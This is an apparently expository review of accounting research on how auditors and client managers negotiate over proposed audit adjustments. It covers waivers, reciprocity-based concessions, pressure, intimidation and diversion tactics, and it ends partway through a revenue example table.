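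Waiving small adjustments isn't always harmless. Choudhary and colleagues found that waived adjustments were linked to material misstatements and to companies' incentives to meet earnings targets. The following year, auditors did more work, charged more and proposed more adjustments. This is a correlation, and companies that resist corrections may simply keep worse books. Still, the link to material misstatements would be surprising if every waived item had been immaterial.

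In the best-known case, Enron restated its accounts in 2001, and $92 million of the reduction in its earnings for 1997 to 2000 came from what it called "prior year proposed audit adjustments and reclassifications".

The clean record in *Auditor-Client Interactions in the Changed UK Regulatory Environment* doesn't contradict these figures, because the British interviews covered important issues. Counting every small item on the same companies' lists might have given results closer to the American data.

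### Which items go uncorrected

Small items are the obvious ones to waive, and the standards permit it. Nelson and colleagues found that auditors were more likely to require adjustment of attempts they considered material. Auditors may also waive some small items as a tactic to win a larger adjustment.

Braun gave 155 audit partners and managers cases in which the proposed adjustments exceeded materiality, either individually or in aggregate. The standards don't allow auditors to waive the adjustments in either case, but the participants were more willing to waive several individually immaterial items that added up to a material amount than a single material item.

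Auditors are also more likely to waive a misstatement that depends on judgment, such as an error in a warranty reserve, than a clear mistake, such as a mistyped invoice. Messier and Schmidt's review lists three studies of actual adjustments and several experiments that found this pattern. A precise rule doesn't guarantee a correction, however. Nelson and colleagues found that auditors were less likely to adjust when a company had structured a transaction around a precise standard, for example by drafting a lease to fall just within a numerical limit. The company has then followed the letter of the rule, so the auditor has little to object to.

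When a company overstates its profit, the correction reduces income, and managers usually dislike these corrections most. Nelson and colleagues found that managers tried more often to increase the current year's income than to decrease it, but auditors were more likely to require correction of the increases. This fits McCracken's assumption that overstatement is worse for auditors than understatement.

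Data from China suggest the same thing, although they cover adjustments that companies recorded rather than waived. In *The effect of audit adjustments on earnings quality*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2016) found that year-end adjustments reduced accruals, the part of profit that has not yet turned into cash, and made earnings smoother and more persistent. But the adjustments did not reduce the jump at zero in the distribution of earnings, where suspiciously many companies report a small profit and few report a small loss.

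The link between waivers and earnings targets in the PCAOB data is consistent with auditors being more lenient with companies close to a target. The jump on its own is weaker evidence of this, because cookie-jar accounting helps produce what looks like a jump in Yim's simulations.

So income-reducing corrections probably aren't the most waived in general, though they may be at risk when a target is close.

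Auditors are also lenient about errors that cancel out. *The resolution of audit-detected misstatements* (Ruhnke and Schmidt, 2019) analysed a large sample of adjustments at a German Big 4 firm and found that offsetting effects on income played a key part in which ones the auditors waived. Suppose the warranty reserve is $1.1 million too low and the allowance for bad debts is $0.9 million too high. Profit is overstated by only $0.2 million, but two figures in the accounts are badly wrong. Under ISA 450, other misstatements are "unlikely" to offset a material one, though it may be appropriate to offset errors within the same account. In an extreme case, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Waste Management's executives secretly used offsetting, or "netting", to erase about $490 million of expenses and earlier misstatements.

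Joe, Wright and Wright also found that waivers were more common for adjustments that had come up in earlier years and for clients the firm had audited for longer, though they saw no sign that the firm was favouring its long-standing clients. An error may seem less urgent after both sides have tolerated it for three years.

Auditors who earn higher fees don't seem to be more lenient. Keune and Johnstone (2012), in *Materiality Judgments and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements*, found that auditors were less likely to let managers waive material misstatements as audit fees rose, and that audit committees with more financial expertise were also less likely to allow it. Higher fees may simply pay for more work. In Braun's experiment, the client's relative fees had no effect on auditors' decisions.

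### What nobody outside can see

Every rate above counts only adjustments that somebody proposed or remembered. Like the surveys of negotiations, these studies miss cases where an auditor expects a fight and never raises the matter. A firm full of such auditors would have a low waiver rate even though they often gave way.

There is some evidence that auditors can make fewer adjustments even when the accounts are no cleaner. Lennox and Wu (2022), in *Mandatory Internal Control Audits, Audit Adjustments, and Financial Reporting Quality*, studied a Chinese rule that made auditors disclose weaknesses in their clients' internal controls. They argue that the rule worsened conflicts between auditors and clients, and that auditors then became less likely to detect and correct misstatements.

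Outsiders can't see the evidence that auditors and managers exchanged either. Before the PCAOB data were available, many researchers inferred auditors' materiality judgments from indirect sources, and *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* includes Keune and Johnstone's study in this earlier work. Even working papers are an imperfect record, because the person who made the concession also writes the explanation and has an incentive to describe splitting the difference as revising an estimate.

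To measure how much an auditor gave away, a researcher needs to know what the auditor would have proposed if nobody had objected. Fisher (1984) made an early attempt to find this out in *Auditor-Client Negotiations of Adjustments to Financial Statements*. Twenty experienced auditors each played two bargaining games against a computer that simulated a company's management. The audit staff had proposed adjustments that the company hadn't recorded. Fisher recorded each auditor's first and final proposals, and what the auditor said they would have proposed if the client hadn't resisted.

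The extra question matters because an opening proposal is a poor baseline for measuring concessions. An auditor might privately want a $1.4 million adjustment, open at $1.8 million to leave room for bargaining, and settle at $1.4 million. Measured from the opening proposal, this auditor conceded $0.4 million, but still got the full adjustment they wanted. Another auditor might also want $1.4 million but expect the manager to resist, so they open at $1.0 million and get it. By the same measure this auditor conceded nothing, even though the expected resistance lowered the adjustment by $0.4 million.

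Fisher varied the client's financial strength, the type of error and the order of the cases, but most of the expected differences did not appear. The order of the cases affected the visible concession, which is the change from the first proposal to the final one. Financial strength and error type in combination affected the gap between the final proposal and the no-resistance figure. Both results are weak evidence because the study made so many comparisons with only 20 people, but it is notable that different factors affected the two measures.

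The no-resistance figure is also hypothetical. Auditors who have just given way may not know what they would have done without resistance, or may prefer to believe they would have done the same. Giving other auditors the same case with a management that agrees would provide a more reliable baseline.

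## How auditors bargain, including concessions made on purpose

An auditor may start a negotiation with other numbers in mind besides the no-resistance figure in Fisher's experiment. Later researchers usually ask about three, which van Elten (2018) describes in *Essays on Experimental Audit Research*. The goal is the adjustment the auditor hopes to get, the initial offer is the amount the auditor plans to open with, and the limit is the smallest adjustment the auditor would accept and still give a clean opinion.

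In the warranty dispute, the auditor's goal and initial offer could both be $1.4 million. If there are no other uncorrected errors, the limit is just over $0.4 million, because a smaller adjustment would leave a material error. That gives the auditor almost $1 million of room, and a CFO who can guess the materiality figure knows roughly how far the auditor could come down.

In ordinary bargaining, people set their limits by their alternatives. Someone with a standing offer of $500 for a bicycle won't sell it for $450. The auditor's alternatives are to qualify the opinion, give an adverse one, or resign. All of these hurt the company, which gives the auditor leverage, but the audit firm can also lose the client, and none of them corrects the reserve. The auditor is therefore supposed to set the limit by the evidence and materiality, however unpleasant the alternatives are.

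### Where each side opens

The company makes the first offer, because its opening position is the unaudited balance. The CFO proposed a $2.0 million reserve before the auditor had looked at any claims.

In the simplified bargaining example based on Antle and Nalebuff's model, the auditor did best by opening high, but real auditors seem reluctant to do this. *Client Characteristics and the Negotiation Tactics of Auditors* (Hatfield, Agoglia and Sanchez, 2007) cites a 2003 study by Ng and Tan, whose findings suggest that auditors don't inflate proposed adjustments when they expect to negotiate, perhaps because they consider it unprofessional. It also cites *A comparison of auditor and client initial negotiation positions and tactics* (Bame-Aldred and Kida, 2007), which compared the two sides in a dispute over when to recognise revenue.

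CFOs may also be more willing to concede than auditors. Bennett, Hatfield and Stefaniak (2015), in *The Effect of Deadline Pressure on Pre-Negotiation Positions*, compared the judgments of auditors and CFOs before a negotiation. In a conference version, *The Effect of End-of-Engagement Deadline Pressure on Auditor-Client Negotiations*, the CFOs were willing to concede more overall. This makes sense if the auditor's opening figure is an honest estimate. A CFO who first proposes a small adjustment can accept a larger one without embarrassment, but an auditor who lowers the figure has to explain in the audit file what changed.

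The company's starting point can still influence the auditor. Hatfield, Houston and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Magnitude of Audit Difference and Prior Client Concessions*, found that auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the gap between the company's balance and their own estimate was large, although a large gap ought to have the opposite effect. The settlements were also smaller. The auditors' initial positions fully explained this, so the auditors had made the concession before the manager replied.

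### Giving up trivial items in plain view

An auditor can make concessions without inflating any adjustment. Sanchez, in *Auditor-client negotiations of financial statement adjustments*, described a "Concession Strategy" in which the auditor proposes more adjustments than a clean opinion requires, then waives some of the immaterial ones. The strategy relies on reciprocity, the widespread social rule that people should return favours.

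Suppose the audit team in the warranty dispute has also found three small errors that overstate profit: a $4,000 travel bill in the wrong month, a $6,000 repair recorded as equipment and a $3,000 sale counted twice. All three are clearly trivial, so the partner could drop them without telling the CFO. Instead, the partner lists them with the $1.4 million adjustment. At the meeting, the partner goes through the small errors, says the company can leave them uncorrected, and then asks for the warranty correction. The three errors stay in the accounts, as they would have if the partner had kept quiet, but the CFO has now seen the auditor give something up.

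Sanchez, Agoglia and Hatfield (2007), in *The effect of auditors' use of a reciprocity-based strategy on auditor-client negotiations*, showed some controllers and CFOs an auditor raising and then waiving trivial adjustments, and showed others only the significant ones. Those who saw the waivers were more willing to record significant adjustments that reduced income, whether these were matters of fact or judgment. They were also more satisfied with the auditor and more inclined to keep the audit firm.

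In a separate experiment, auditors also expected that disclosing the waived items would make clients more satisfied and more likely to stay. This gives auditors a commercial reason to use the tactic even when it does not improve the accounts.

### When auditors use the tactic

Hatfield, Agoglia and Sanchez ran two experiments on the auditor's side of the negotiation. For the first, they recruited 60 audit managers and partners from large international firms, who had about ten years' experience on average. Each participant received a list of eight errors that overstated income. Four were significant, and the other four were so small that correcting all four would not have changed earnings per share. For each error, participants could insist on a correction, raise the error but be willing to waive it, or drop it without telling management.

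The researchers varied two facts about the client. Half the participants read that the manager was reasonable in such discussions, and the other half read that the manager was contentious and extremely reluctant to record anything. In each group, some also learned that the company was seeking bids for next year's audit. The table shows the average number of trivial items, out of four, that participants waived in front of management.

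| Manager's style | Company not seeking bids | Company seeking bids |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Competitive | 1.20 | 2.60 |

Only the bottom right-hand figure differs reliably from the others. Neither a difficult manager nor the risk of losing the client made much difference alone. When both were present, auditors waived more than twice as many items, and most of these waivers were planned. They had raised an average of 2.53 trivial items that they said they would waive if it helped secure the important corrections.

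The four groups ended up with much the same accounts. Participants in every group required about four and a half of the eight corrections, and only one of the 60 let a significant item go. The 2005 draft of *The Effect of Client Characteristics on the Negotiation Tactics of Auditors* concluded that the tactic made the process easier but did not affect the quality of the accounts. But the tactic could not have improved the result in this experiment, because the simulated manager had agreed to record all the significant items.

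A difference was possible in their other experiment. The company was seeking bids, its manager was difficult, and the audit team had proposed a $2.54 million adjustment to warranty expense. Half the participants also had three trivial items on their list, and the engagement partner suggested opening the meeting by waiving those items. The other participants had only the warranty item. The simulated manager first offered to record $500,000, then offered to split the difference after the auditor replied.

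| Average amount | With trivial items to waive | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's goal | $2.39 million | $1.92 million |
| Auditor's limit | $1.96 million | $1.32 million |
| First counter-offer | $2.20 million | $1.76 million |
| Second counter-offer | $1.97 million | $1.42 million |

These differences are large. The limits differ by about 0.9 standard deviations, although the sample was small (the draft's text mentions 40 participants, while its tables list 22 in each group). The auditors with something to waive also expected much less resistance, about 5.5 on a ten-point scale compared with 8.5 for the others. When the researchers controlled for this expectation, the tactic had no significant effect on goals or limits.

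The tactic seems to have worked by changing how nervous the auditors felt. It can't have influenced the manager, because a computer played that role, made its offers by a fixed rule, and accepted whatever the auditor proposed in the second counter-offer.

The limits are the most worrying numbers in the table. Both groups had the same warranty evidence, so limits based on evidence and materiality should have been the same in both. In the group without the tactic, auditors were willing to accept, on average, about half of the correction their own team had proposed. The experiment may be better evidence of how far expecting an argument can lower an auditor's standards than of the value of trivial concessions.

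### Timing, order and persuasion

An auditor who plans to concede something also has to decide when. Tan and Trotman (2010), in *Effects of the Timing of Auditors' Income-Reducing Adjustment Concessions*, had financial officers negotiate with a hypothetical auditor who made concessions early, gradually or late. The officers offered larger income-reducing adjustments when the concessions came gradually or late. Larger offers were linked to greater satisfaction with the outcome, which was linked to a stronger intention to keep the auditor.

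The best time to concede depends on who is conceding. In *Effect of Concession-Timing Strategies in Auditor–Client Negotiations*, Sun, Tan and Zhang (2015) compared the same concessions made at the start, gradually or at the end. Conceding at the end worked better than conceding at the start for auditors, while the reverse was true for financial managers. Gradual concessions worked well for both. They attribute the difference to norms about how each party should behave, and participants' perceptions of those norms fitted this explanation.

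This is awkward advice for auditors. If the CFO produces failure data that justify reducing the adjustment from $1.4 million to $1.1 million, the auditor should reduce it that day. Waiting until the last meeting might win a larger correction, but until then the auditor would be defending a figure they no longer believed. If there is no new evidence, good timing doesn't justify the reduction. Auditors can legitimately choose when to concede only on items they may properly waive, which are usually small.

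Auditors also choose whether to raise issues together or one at a time. In Perreault, Kida and Piercey (2017), *The Relative Effectiveness of Simultaneous versus Sequential Negotiation Strategies in Auditor-Client Negotiations*, participants negotiated several adjustments with a simulated auditor. They conceded significantly more in total and liked the auditor better when the auditor raised the issues together. They also conceded more when the larger issues came first.

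That last result needn't conflict with waiving the small items before asking for the large one, because the auditor never intends to win the small items and they needn't count as issues in the negotiation. The partner could put everything on one list, say at once that the company can ignore the trivial items, and make the warranty reserve the first issue to negotiate. Holding back known problems for weeks to discuss everything in one meeting would be a mistake, though, because late objections irritate finance directors.

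What the auditor says matters as well. Journal of Accountancy's *Highlights of audit research* (2012) summarises a 2011 experiment by Perreault and Kida, in which 147 experienced managers played the controller of a company whose auditor wanted a higher warranty expense. The auditor used one of four arguments:

- the audit firm might qualify its opinion
- the firm's quality-control department would review the matter
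- a technical partner would review it independently
- other companies handled similar issues in the way the auditor recommended

The comparison with other companies worked best. The threat of a qualified opinion also worked, but the researchers cautioned against it because an auditor who doesn't follow through loses credibility. Warnings about internal reviews were less effective. Managers cooperated more when the auditor's tone was supportive. *Audit negotiations*, a study of experienced CFOs and financial officers, found that a tactic that doesn't suit the auditor's general approach to the client may make the company less willing to record an adjustment.

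Of the four arguments, the comparison with other companies comes closest to a reason for changing the figure. If every competitor estimates warranty costs from three years of claims and this company uses six months, the CFO has to explain the difference. But other companies' practice doesn't show how often this company's products break, so a manager who gives in to the comparison alone is also conceding on weak evidence.

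### Can giving way produce more accurate accounts?

The case for the reciprocity tactic rests mostly on the amounts involved. In the eight-item experiment, correcting all four trivial errors would have changed income by about 0.03% of sales, or $29,000 for a company with sales of $100 million. In the warranty experiment, the auditors who had trivial items to waive asked for about $550,000 more in their second counter-offer. If Sanchez and colleagues are right that managers also become more cooperative, the auditor gets a much larger correction by waiving errors that the auditor would have ignored anyway. In the published version, Hatfield, Agoglia and Sanchez (2008) conclude that reciprocity "can actually result in more conservative financial statements".

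But more conservative accounts aren't necessarily more accurate. If the correct adjustment was $2.54 million, the tactic reduced the average shortfall from $1.12 million to $0.57 million. If it was $1.4 million, the auditors who didn't use the tactic were almost exactly right, and those who did overshot by more than half a million dollars. The researchers measured how much the auditors asked for, which is a good measure of quality only when the auditor's estimate is better than the company's. That is a reasonable assumption for a reserve the audit team has properly tested, but less so when the CFO has evidence the team hasn't seen.

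One objection to this tactic is that waived errors can add up to a material amount. How quickly they do depends on what the auditor counts as trivial. Hatfield and colleagues cite a 2004 framework in which nine accounting firms defined an inconsequential item as one below 20% of materiality. If materiality were $1.0 million, an auditor using that limit could waive six errors of $190,000 each, or $1.14 million in total. The tactic avoids this problem only if the items fall below the much lower "clearly trivial" threshold, as the errors in the experiments did.

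When an error builds up over several years, having waived it earlier can also weaken the auditor's bargaining position. In *Interactive Auditor-Client Negotiations*, Hatfield, Mullis and Trotman (2022) paired experienced auditors with financial officers to negotiate online. The pairs agreed on smaller adjustments when the error had accumulated over time. In a conference version of the paper, the researchers explain that auditors felt partly to blame for having waived the adjustment in earlier years.

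The pairs agreed on even smaller adjustments when correcting an accumulated difference would have increased income. Managers successfully argued that the lower profit was the conservative choice. A company with a cookie-jar reserve could make the same argument.

Managers may also learn to recognise the tactic. A CFO who sees the partner give up three trivial items every year will eventually realise that the partner never wanted them, and a CFO who used to be an auditor will know from the start. Most of these experiments can't detect such learning because, as van Elten points out, the participants have no real history with each other. Hatfield and colleagues called for research on negotiations that repeat over several periods. The tactic probably gains less in the fifth year of an audit than in a single simulated meeting.

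The objection of principle is that the tactic trades findings for concessions. An auditor lists an error because it is an error, and whether the company corrects it shouldn't depend on what happens to the warranty reserve. In defence of the tactic, the amounts are accurate, and the CFO learns about mistakes that the auditor would otherwise have left in the working papers. If the tactic is deceptive, it is because the auditor presents the waiver as a concession when they would have waived the small items anyway. The partner could avoid this by saying that the items are below the threshold, though the CFO might then feel less obliged to give something in return.

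Reciprocity also works on auditors, which is the greater danger. In the 2010 experiment by Hatfield, Houston and colleagues, auditors proposed smaller adjustments to an estimate when the client had already conceded on another issue. The earlier concession wasn't evidence about the estimate, even if it was proper. A CFO who readily corrects an inventory error may therefore face a smaller warranty adjustment later.

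## How managers try to change an auditor's mind

A manager can influence an auditor without offering evidence, for example by accepting one correction to win a concession on another. Researchers have tested several other tactics in experiments on practising auditors.

In these experiments, persuasion means trying to change what the auditor believes or will accept without adding evidence. Suppose the auditor has asked for failure data on the redesigned product. If the CFO hands over the repair records, that is evidence, and the auditor should consider it even if the CFO is rude. If the CFO explains for the third time that the new design is better, that is persuasion. If the CFO mentions that the board may invite other firms to bid for next year's audit, that is a threat. It makes insisting on the adjustment riskier for the auditor, but gives no reason to think the adjustment is wrong.

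These categories overlap a little in practice. A CFO who refuses any compromise is trying to convince the auditor that arguing is pointless, but the refusal also implies that arguing would mean weeks of unpleasantness.

| Tactic | In the warranty dispute | How it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Contending | The CFO insists on $2.0 million and won't discuss anything higher | The auditor expects to win less |
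| Repetition | The CFO brings up the redesign at every meeting | A familiar claim seems truer |
| Intimidation | A manager snaps at the junior auditor who asks for failure data | The junior stops asking |
| Admitting or denying a fault | The CFO admits a small lapse in the claims records, or denies any | An admission builds trust, while a denial distances the CFO from the fault |
| Diversion | The CFO warns the team about a different account | The team spends less time on the reserve |

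A manager can also persuade an auditor without being forceful or evasive, by giving a confident or well-worded explanation that makes the claim seem plausible.

### Insisting and refusing to move

When a CFO is stubborn, the auditor may become stubborn too, because people tend to treat others as others treat them. But level-of-aspiration theory, which comes from research on bargaining, predicts that a tough opponent lowers people's targets and a soft one raises them. An auditor who wanted the full $1.4 million adjustment may come to see $0.7 million as a good result if the CFO won't consider any reserve above $2.0 million.

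*Concession, Contention, and Accountability in Auditor-Client Negotiations* (Ramsay, Bergner and Peffer, 2015) tested how experienced auditors respond to different client tactics. The auditors were more likely to waive material adjustments when the client used contending tactics, but not when the client used concessionary ones. This fits level-of-aspiration theory better than simple reciprocity, under which auditors would have waived more for clients who made concessions.

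Hatfield, Houston and colleagues found earlier that auditors proposed smaller adjustments after a client had conceded on another issue. The two findings may be compatible, because auditors might accept a smaller adjustment to an estimate in return for a concession but still refuse to drop a material item.

Ramsay and colleagues also reminded some of the auditors that a strict concurring partner (an older name for the engagement quality reviewer) would review their work. The reminder made auditors less inclined to waive material adjustments. A reviewer brings no new evidence about the disputed figure, so this suggests that the contentious client hadn't convinced many of the auditors. Auditors who had been convinced could have given the reviewer a better reason for the waiver than the CFO's refusal to budge.

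By contrast, in *Auditor-Client Disagreements and Independence* (2014), a field study of real disagreements recalled by experienced auditors, clients' pressure tactics did not appear to influence whether auditors conceded anything. When auditors conceded nothing, their relationship with the client was usually unaffected or stronger afterwards.

This is somewhat reassuring, but auditors may prefer to remember the times they stood firm. Even if they remembered every dispute accurately, a real effect of pressure could be hidden if managers use it mainly when their case is weak, because auditors have better grounds for holding firm in those disputes. An experiment avoids this second problem because the researcher, rather than the manager, decides who faces pressure.

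### Saying it again

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Does repetition impair auditors' judgments?* (Green, 2008) examined whether auditors are prone to it. In an analytical procedure, each audit senior judged how likely either six or ten explanations were. Some of the explanations were repeated, and some involved an accounting error.

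Repeating explanations did not make them more believable overall, but it made them seem more likely on the short lists and less likely on the long ones. Repetition also made innocent explanations seem more likely and errors less likely.

Repeating an innocent explanation is therefore most likely to help a CFO when the auditor has thought of few alternatives. If the audit team has considered only two reasons for a low warranty reserve, the redesign and a mistake, hearing about the redesign every week may help the CFO. If the team has also considered a backlog of unprocessed claims, a change in the warranty terms and a fall in repair prices, the repetition may do nothing or even backfire. The auditor can fix this problem fairly easily by listing more possible reasons.

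### Making it unpleasant to ask

Junior auditors gather much of their evidence by going to a manager's office and asking for it, and the manager is often older, more experienced and better at accounting. In *The Effect of the Social Mismatch between Staff Auditors and Client Management* (2013), Bennett and Hatfield found that junior auditors collected less evidence when they had to deal with such a manager, and that the option of asking by email reduced the problem. Saiewitz, in *The Effects of an Auditor's Communication Mode and Professional Tone* (2014), notes research indicating that junior auditors tend to make client inquiries by email. Email is convenient, but they may also use it to avoid meeting managers in person.

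This can happen without any hostility from the manager, though some managers are hostile. Gimbar, who interviewed staff auditors with other researchers, told Insight Magazine that every auditor had a story about a negative or hostile client. The auditors often felt unprepared for meetings with clients, and thought that client staff didn't understand why auditors needed particular documents. Some of the hostility may therefore be irritation at a stranger's request rather than a tactic.

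For *The influence of client incivility and coping strategies on audit professionals' judgments* (2025), Mokhtar, Bauer and Hillison first surveyed 70 auditors in Canada and the United States, from entry level to partner. Mokhtar reports in *Rudeness is hurting auditors' ability to protect the public* (2025) that 77% had met clients who rudely told them how to do their work or cast doubt on their methods. A third said a client had bullied them.

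In one experiment, 114 experienced auditors read about a meeting between an auditor and a client who wanted a particular inventory write-down and based it on weak assumptions. In one version, the client was openly rude. Auditors who read that version were less likely to challenge the figure, unless the researchers had encouraged them to deal with the rudeness actively, for example by bringing in a senior colleague. The researchers attribute the effect to emotional distress. The auditors only read about the rude client, so meeting one might have a stronger effect.

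The University of Florida's *Uncooperative clients can undermine audit quality, according to new study* (2025) describes four studies by Michael Ricci and Dan Rimkus, which suggest that some managers would be uncooperative on purpose to deter auditors. The studies looked at clients who answer slowly, hand over disorganised evidence, make themselves hard to reach or behave aggressively. Auditors, especially younger ones, recognised such clients as riskier but examined them less closely. In one experiment, experienced client managers who were deliberately misreporting were more likely to be uncooperative. They correctly expected this to deter auditors, even though it looked suspicious.

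Obstruction is some evidence against the manager. An auditor who can't get the failure data after four requests should be more worried about the warranty reserve than one who got it the same day. The auditors in these studies seem to have understood this, but they didn't act on it.

This may also explain a finding that seems to contradict the others. Hammersley and Rowley's working paper, *Intimidation and Information Repetition* (2025), found, according to Wang's summary, that auditors thought more skeptically when the client was intimidating. That result is hopeful, but an auditor can think more skeptically and still ask fewer questions.

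### Admitting a small fault or denying everything

Some managers have to explain a failure that the auditor has already found. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, auditors may also have to give an opinion on a company's internal controls, the procedures for preventing or catching errors in its accounts. If the auditor finds that employees skipped a procedure, the control may not work, or the lapse may be an occasional slip that could happen in any system. Managers have good reason to argue that it was a slip, because companies often replace their CFO within six months of reporting a material weakness in their controls, according to *Management Persuasion Tactics* (Wolfe, Mauldin and Diaz, 2009).

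Wolfe and colleagues gave 106 senior auditors from a Big 4 firm a case about a manufacturer. Each auditor read a conversation with a client manager and then assessed two lapses that could have contributed to a more than inconsequential misstatement. Every lapse happened because employees hadn't followed procedures. The researchers varied whether the manager conceded an inconsequential deficiency or denied any deficiency, and whether the lapses were IT security breaches or breakdowns in manual controls.

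For the IT breaches, the concession worked better than the denial. The auditors found the manager's explanation more adequate, blamed management less and judged the deficiency less significant. For the manual controls, there was no difference between the two responses. The researchers had expected this pattern. They theorized that admitting fault earns trust but also ties the manager to the failure, and that which effect is stronger depends on the setting.

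The manager in this experiment conceded only a minor problem, and so implicitly denied a serious one. An admission is normally evidence that something is wrong, but this one made auditors think the problem was less serious, although the underlying lapse was the same. It's reasonable for an auditor to welcome a manager taking responsibility, since that manager may be more likely to fix the control next year, but this doesn't make last year's breach less serious.

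### Drawing attention elsewhere

The tactics so far concern things the auditor has asked about or is likely to, but a manager can also try to keep the auditor busy elsewhere. Luippold (2009), in *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, compares this to a magician's misdirection and reports a conversation with a former technology company manager who had done something similar. When auditors found corrections that would reduce earnings, the manager pointed them towards others that would increase earnings. This resembles the offsetting entries that US standards treat as a possible sign of bias.

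Luippold asked 76 auditors, with four years' experience on average, to look for errors in the accounts of a fictional packaging company. The company had beaten analysts' earnings forecasts by about 2.5 cents a share, but only because it had understated employee compensation by about $450,000. The case set materiality at $100,000. Luippold spread the error over four accounts to make it harder to see, and varied two things:

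- Some auditors learned from management that the person in charge of property, equipment and other long-term assets had left, and that the replacement came from the factory floor and had little accounting experience.
- Some auditors received accounts with two easy errors in those same assets. One understated depreciation and the other overstated amortisation, by about $450,000 each, so together they had no effect on profit.

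The auditors could list as many suspected errors as they liked, so Luippold needed a score that didn't reward guessing. An auditor who missed the compensation error scored zero. One who found it scored 1 / (1 + the number of wrong accounts listed), so naming the right account along with three wrong ones scored 0.25.

Only 25 of the 76 auditors (32.9%) found the compensation error. Those whom management had directed to error-free long-term assets were unlikely to find it. Auditors did best when management had directed them to the same assets but the assets contained planted errors. Luippold attributes this to the auditors becoming suspicious after finding the easy errors and then looking harder at everything else.

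That is plausible, but clean accounts may also take longer to check, because an auditor who has been told to expect trouble can keep looking for an error that isn't there. An auditor who finds two errors can record them and move on.

The effect of planted errors alone is less clear. Luippold's percentages imply that 14 of the 36 auditors who received accounts with planted errors (39%) found the compensation error, compared with 11 of the other 40 (28%). That gap could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

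A diversionary statement is hard to guard against because it may be true. The asset accountant in the case really had left, and a good auditor would want to know that an inexperienced person had taken over. The auditor should take the warning seriously without treating it as a reason to do less work on compensation, which management hadn't mentioned.

### Do auditors soften or stiffen?

The evidence conflicts most on forceful tactics. *Pressures on Audit Partner's Negotiation Strategy and Decision Making* reports another experiment, in which highly experienced auditors generally resisted more explicit client pressure but were more likely to agree to aggressive accounting when the pressure was subtle.

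| Study | Auditors | Manager's behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsay and colleagues | Experienced | Contending | More willing to waive material adjustments |
| Mokhtar and colleagues | Experienced | Rude | Less likely to challenge a weak figure |
| Ricci and Rimkus | Especially younger ones | Uncooperative | Saw more risk but scrutinised less |
| Hammersley and Rowley | Auditors | Intimidating | More skeptical thinking |
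| *Pressures on Audit Partner's Negotiation Strategy* | Highly experienced | Explicit or subtle pressure | Resisted explicit pressure more than subtle |

Rank alone doesn't explain the pattern, because experienced auditors appear on both sides. But it may affect what an auditor gives up. Under pressure, a staff auditor can avoid asking for a document, while a partner can waive an adjustment. The staff auditor's omission is harder to catch, because the partner reviews the evidence in the file and may not notice that a document is missing.

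A more promising explanation seems to be that auditors resist pressure that looks improper. If a CFO says "sign this or we'll find another firm", the auditor can recognise an attack on their independence and may feel obliged to resist. A CFO who keeps insisting that $2.0 million is right is negotiating in the normal way, so the auditor has nothing obvious to object to. This would explain why auditors resisted explicit pressure but gave way to subtle pressure and to contending. It also fits a finding, described by the Smith School of Business, that auditors who felt the pressure was too intense proposed larger adjustments.

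The result for rude clients is harder to fit into this pattern, because rudeness is hardly subtle, yet auditors still became less likely to challenge the figure. Perhaps rudeness is unpleasant enough to avoid but not serious enough to report. Mokhtar and colleagues defined incivility as minor disrespect and treated bullying as more serious, so their experiment doesn't show how auditors would respond to bullying.

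It could also matter whether auditors record an estimate before they hear from the manager. An auditor who has already recorded a reserve estimate of $3.4 million has a position to defend, and anyone reading the file can see if it changes. If the auditor meets the CFO first, they may form a lower estimate without feeling that they gave way. In the studies by Wolfe and colleagues and by Mokhtar and colleagues, auditors made their assessments after reading the manager's account. But having a position is evidently not enough protection, because the auditors who faced a contentious client were considering whether to waive adjustments that had already been proposed.

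None of these experiments isolates the effect of timing. A direct test would give all the auditors the same evidence and the same difficult CFO, but ask half of them to record an estimate before the meeting. If researchers also varied whether the CFO was stubborn or plainly improper, and recorded both what the auditors thought and what they did, they could separate most of these explanations. For now, the safest reading is that forceful behaviour often makes auditors more suspicious but less willing to act on their suspicions, except perhaps when the pressure is blatant.

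### Influence before there is a dispute

A manager who controls what the auditor sees may never need to argue. In Daoust and Malsch's *When the client is a former auditor*, 36 former auditors who now worked on the client's side described how they dealt with their auditors. Daoust and Malsch identified six methods: filtering information, bonding, teaching, coaching, questioning and monitoring. Several of these can help an audit. For example, a new staff auditor probably needs someone to explain how the company processes warranty claims.

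But the manager teaching the auditor also has an interest in the result, and may know more about auditing than the auditor does. "I had more experience as an auditor than the senior in charge," one participant says in CPA Ontario's account of the study. A manager with that experience knows which documents an audit team usually requests and which questions it tends not to ask.

*Audit team defence mechanisms* draws on interviews with 18 client staff at seven listed companies and gives two more direct examples. Client staff could delay information or choose samples for the auditors in advance. If the accounts department picks the 20 warranty claims that the team will test, the team may find no errors and still learn little about the other claims. Similarly, failure data that arrive the night before the deadline will get less scrutiny than data that arrive in October.

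Incomplete information from management can greatly reduce audit quality even when nobody is hostile. Luippold describes a 1991 experiment by Bedard and Biggs in which auditors performed an analytical review with complete information from management, incomplete information or none. The researchers scored audit quality at 73% with complete information and 32% with incomplete information.

In the warranty dispute, the auditor knows the reserve is in question. If the claims department had left its most expensive repairs out of the report it prepared for the audit team, the evidence might have supported a reserve of about $2.0 million, the same as the company's figure. The auditor would then have proposed no adjustment, and the file would show no sign of a problem even though the reserve was $1.4 million too low.

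## Accepting a plausible explanation without evidence

A manager doesn't need to hide records or wear the auditor down if the auditor takes explanations on trust. In the warranty dispute, the CFO says the redesigned product will fail less often but has supplied no failure data. Suppose the partner reasons that companies usually redesign products to improve them, and therefore lowers the $1.4 million adjustment. The only new item in the file is the CFO's statement, though the partner may feel that the evidence has changed.

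The mistake is to treat an explanation as proven when the auditor knows only that it would account for the figure if it were true. Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review in Reducing the Risk*, studied the more harmful case, in which the auditor accepts a client's innocent explanation although the accounts contain an error or irregularity. An auditor can make the same mistake about a true explanation and never find out, because nothing goes wrong afterwards.

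### The step between asking and concluding

Suppose a furniture maker has recorded revenue of $43.0 million. Last year's revenue was $40.0 million, and the warehouse shipped about the same number of items in both years, so the auditor expects about $40.0 million again. When the auditor asks about the $3.0 million gap, the CFO replies that the company raised prices by 10% on 1 July.

| Step | What the auditor learns | Amount unexplained |
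|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Revenue should be about $40.0 million | |
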